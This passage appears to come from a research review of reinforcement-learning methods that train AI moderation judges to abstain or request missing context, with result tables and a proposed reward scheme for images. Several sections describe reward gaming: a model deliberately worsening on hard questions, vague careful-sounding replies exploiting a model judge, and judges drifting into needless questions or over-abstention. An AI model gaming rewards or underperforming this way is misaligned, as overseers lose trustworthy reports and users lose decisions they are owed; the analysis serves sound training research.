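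KARL bases the reward for abstaining on the group of answers. If at least one answer in the group is right, the method treats the question as one the model can answer, and abstaining earns −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is right, abstaining earns 1. To avoid the early trap, half the questions in the first stage of training use an ordinary reward that gives nothing for abstaining. The table shows Llama's results on one set of questions, with scores calculated per 100 questions.

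| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score if k = 1 | Score if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| Three-way reward, k = 1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 | −7.4 |

KARL answers more questions correctly than the three-way reward but also makes more mistakes. It scores better only when a wrong verdict counts less than 1.5 times as much as a right one, so a platform that counts wrong verdicts twice as much would prefer the simpler three-way reward here.

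*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the advantage of each abstention by adding 1 − 2r, where r is the share of attempted answers that were right. The adjustment therefore ranges from +1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. They make it after the group calculation because changing the reward itself also reduced the advantage of right answers and lowered accuracy by 0.76 points.

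TIAR's benefit was small. It had a higher F1 for abstention than the three-way reward on 17 of 31 test sets, but if the two were equally good, chance would produce a result at least that favorable more than a third of the time. Pan and colleagues also trained each model only once. On mathematics problems with missing conditions, the test closest to missing context, F1 fell from 78.9 to 77.6 for Llama and rose from 92.9 to 94.0 for Qwen3.

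Both methods treat a right answer as evidence that the model knew it, which is reasonable for factual questions but not for moderation. Suppose a judge makes eight random guesses between two verdicts on the uncaptioned video of the dying man. The chance that all eight are wrong is 1 in 256, so KARL would almost always penalize the judge for abstaining. Labelling the video as underdetermined would avoid this, because neither verdict would count as right.

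Che and colleagues leave abstention out of training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence. It gets more reward the closer its reported confidence is to the outcome, plus a separate reward for a right answer. Without the reward for right answers, the model could gain by getting worse at hard questions and accurately reporting that it would be wrong. When the model is put into use, the developer sets the confidence threshold below which it abstains.

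With this method, the smaller model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The larger model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy in a single run. The software read the confidence from the model's internal state, so it's unclear whether a confidence stated in words would work as well. This method is the most convincing of the three repairs, but it produces only a single number, which can't show whether the judge should ask or defer.

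### Rewarding the missing fact

In *Abstain-R1* (2026), Liang, Zhai and Kang reward the model for identifying what is missing. On an unanswerable question, the model gets 0.3 for replying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it correctly explains why the question can't be answered. On an answerable question, it gets 1 for the right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for "I don't know". For example, one unanswerable problem asks for the value of x² + y without defining y. The model gets the full reward if it says y is undefined, but 0.3 if it says the problem is with x.

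Training started with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which first learned to imitate about 4,600 examples written by DeepSeek-V3. The model then went through reinforcement learning using a collection of 50,000 paired problems, with unanswerable questions making up about 30% of the training mix. During training, a small verifier model compared each explanation with a reference. OpenAI's o4-mini graded the final test.

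| Model | Answerable: right | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained | Unanswerable: also named the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen 3B | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| No reward for naming the gap | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| No imitation stage | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| No penalty for needless abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
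| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, for comparison | 78.6% | 8.5% | 52.2% | 46.5% |

The trained model identified what was missing more often than DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Most of this skill came from the imitation stage, and the 0.7 reward added only about five points. Abstention also improved by about ten points on each of two test sets that Liang and colleagues had not used in training.

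Liang and colleagues conclude that the gains don't come from sacrificing performance on answerable questions, which is true relative to the original model. But the version trained without unanswerable questions scored 10 percentage points higher on the answerable ones than Abstain-R1 did. Abstain-R1 also abstained on a fifth of the questions it should have answered, which would be far too many for a platform where most posts are decidable.

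The reward still favors abstentions that name the missing context over a bare "I don't know". Suppose a judge would be right on 90% of decidable posts, and let u be the chance that a particular post is underdetermined. Ruling has an expected reward of 0.9(1 − u). Abstaining has an expected reward of 2u − 1 if the judge can name the missing fact and 1.3u − 1 if it can't. The judge should therefore abstain when u is above 66% in the first case and above 86% in the second. A judge that finds dark footage hard to read has no missing fact to name, so it gains less by abstaining. When a judge can name the missing fact, it can also ask the poster about it.

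The verifier needs a reference explanation of what context is missing, which researchers can easily supply if they removed the fact themselves. But one reference may not be enough. A photograph of a wound might come without a stated purpose or audience, and if the reference mentioned only one of these, a strict verifier would penalize a judge for asking about the other.

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) rewards a wider range of responses: asking for a missing premise, answering in terms of the unknown quantity, or abstaining if no informative conditional answer exists. This method would suit the conditional verdicts described earlier. It improved Qwen3 and Llama models on 274 problems with missing premises, and their performance on complete problems remained competitive.

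### Training on one example

Some models detect that information is missing but answer anyway. Li and Gu (2026) found in *AbstentionOPSD* that Qwen3-4B's reasoning identified the missing premise in nearly four in five unanswerable questions. The model still answered in 42.7% of those cases, usually after inventing an assumption.

Researchers trained a model to handle unanswerable questions using a single problem about the price of a payphone call, which omits the rate for the first minutes. They instructed one copy of the model to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if it wasn't. A second copy, without the instruction, attempted the problem 32 times per step, and training moved its word choices towards those of the first copy. After ten steps, the second copy responded appropriately to 86.1% of unanswerable test questions, up from 47.0%. The rate was 74.8% with the instruction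 alone and 76.7% after training on more than a thousand problems.

When Li and Gu restored the missing rate and trained on the complete problem, the gain disappeared, so the gain came from the missing information and not merely from extra training. The choice of example also matters, since two other incomplete problems gave almost no improvement. Li and Gu's proposed measure for choosing examples ranked the payphone problem 541st of 599, yet that problem worked better than any of the six they used to test the measure.

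Training also raised needless abstention from zero to 3.2% of answerable questions. If 1% of posts lacked context, these rates would give about 3.7 needless abstentions for every warranted one. The method assumes that the instructed copy abstains at the right times, so most of the frontier models in *RuleSafe-VL* would make poor teachers.

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) addresses the same gap between recognizing that information is missing and abstaining. The model first labels a question as answerable or unanswerable, and part of its reward depends on whether its final response is consistent with that label.

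Li and Gu's model refused harmful requests slightly more often after training. Developers should still check refusals every time, because Lim and colleagues found that changing how a model abstains can also affect whether it refuses.

### Does stating an intent encourage a judge to invent one?

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained safety classifiers to state what a user wants before judging the request. Annotators wrote a one-sentence intent and a harm label for 1,275 prompts that were difficult for an earlier classifier. In the best version, a wrong label received no reward, and the reward for a correct label depended on how well the stated intent matched the annotator's.

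This classifier, based on Llama 3.1 8B, reached an average F1 of 0.836 on five safety tests. A version that also stated the intent but earned no reward for getting it right scored 0.818. GPT-5.4, without special training, scored 0.815. Rewarding the classifier for stating the intent correctly therefore helped. A developer can also check the stated intent to see whether the classifier misunderstood the user or misjudged the harm.

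The method probably encourages inventing an intent when the evidence for one is missing. The annotators saw only the prompts and had to write an intent for each. They could mark a label as uncertain, but the researchers reduced all labels to safe or harmful. The annotators agreed moderately on these two labels, with a kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The classifier therefore learned to commit to one intent on prompts where people often disagreed.

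The classifier could also state the wrong intent. On two of the three test sets, most of the mistakes made by a simpler version trained only by imitation were harmful prompts labelled safe. Often the stated intent repeated the user's cover story. The other training methods corrected many of these errors, but nobody measured how often a classifier stated an intent that the prompt didn't support.

For disguised requests, the benefit may outweigh this risk, because the prompt usually contains clues to what the user wants, whereas an uncaptioned photograph of a lesion has none. A judge that must fill in an intent anyway will guess, and may then treat the guess as evidence. The form should allow "purpose not shown", and training should reward that answer when people who saw only the photograph couldn't determine the purpose either.

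### A proposed training set for images

Most of these studies use text questions with known answers, and the models they train are small. The design below is an untested proposal for a judge of images.

The training data would consist of matched sets like those in the previous section, but with different images. Each set would have four versions of an image, two of which lack the deciding fact. Museums could supply paintings with catalogue records, hospitals could supply medical photographs with patients' consent, and investigators could supply war footage whose origin they have verified.

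People who saw the full context would supply the verdicts. If they permit an image in one context and remove it in another, the image alone doesn't determine the verdict, and the judge should name the fact that differs between the two contexts. Images on which these people still disagree should go into a separate set, as in testing.

Each training label has to match its case. Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to recognize when evidence doesn't support a causal claim. The model rejected 1.1% of sound claims when trained with correct labels and 91.1% when trained with shuffled labels. Other models did the rating, but the difference is too large to dismiss. The correctly trained model also reached 100% on 40 unsupported claims after imitation alone, so a platform should try imitation before paying for reinforcement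 learning.

The set also needs plenty of difficult but decidable posts. According to *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), models abstain too much when such cases are scarce, and the paper describes creating more by adding irrelevant material to sufficient evidence. For images, these could be breast cancer posts that state their purpose in small Portuguese text or deep in a long caption.

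The rewards could be as follows, where c is the penalty for a needless question.

| Response | Decidable post | Underdetermined post |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 1 | None exists |
| Any other verdict | −1 | −1 |
| Asks for the right missing fact | None exists | 1 |
| Abstains without naming the fact | −c | 0.3 |
| Asks a needless or irrelevant question | −c | 0 |

If the judge gets 90% of decidable posts right and knows which fact might be missing, it should ask when the chance that the post is underdetermined exceeds 29% with c at 0, 39% with c at 0.5 and 47% with c at 1. Platforms that expect many dishonest or missing replies could raise c, because asking is less useful there.

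Before training, the developer should calculate what a judge would earn by giving the same response every time. Suppose half the posts are underdetermined, purpose is always the missing fact, and c is 0.5. Asking "Why did you post this?" about every post earns 0.25 on average, while ruling on every post earns −0.1, so training could easily produce a judge that only asks questions. If a quarter of the posts are underdetermined, always asking earns −0.13 and always ruling earns 0.35. Adding four ordinary decidable posts to each set of four versions would give this mix. The missing fact should also vary between provenance, purpose and audience, so that no single question always works.

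Where possible, software should check the named fact against a fixed list. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) trains models to investigate incidents, using "cannot determine" labels from real investigation reports. It found that the models failed to close cases properly when a model judge scored the rewards. A model can game such rewards, for instance with a reply that sounds careful but doesn't identify anything.

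Each training episode should continue after the judge asks a question. The judge would receive a reply, sometimes a false one, and earn its final reward for matching the verdict that investigators had reached. Otherwise it might learn to ask good questions but ignore the answers, or to believe every answer.

A judge trained on this mix would still ask too often on a platform where perhaps one post in a hundred lacks context. Following Che and colleagues, the developer could train it to report the probability that a missing fact would change the verdict. After training, the developer could use a sample of ordinary posts to choose how high that probability must be before the judge asks. The platform could raise or lower this threshold without retraining the judge, for example when a war brings a surge of uncaptioned footage.
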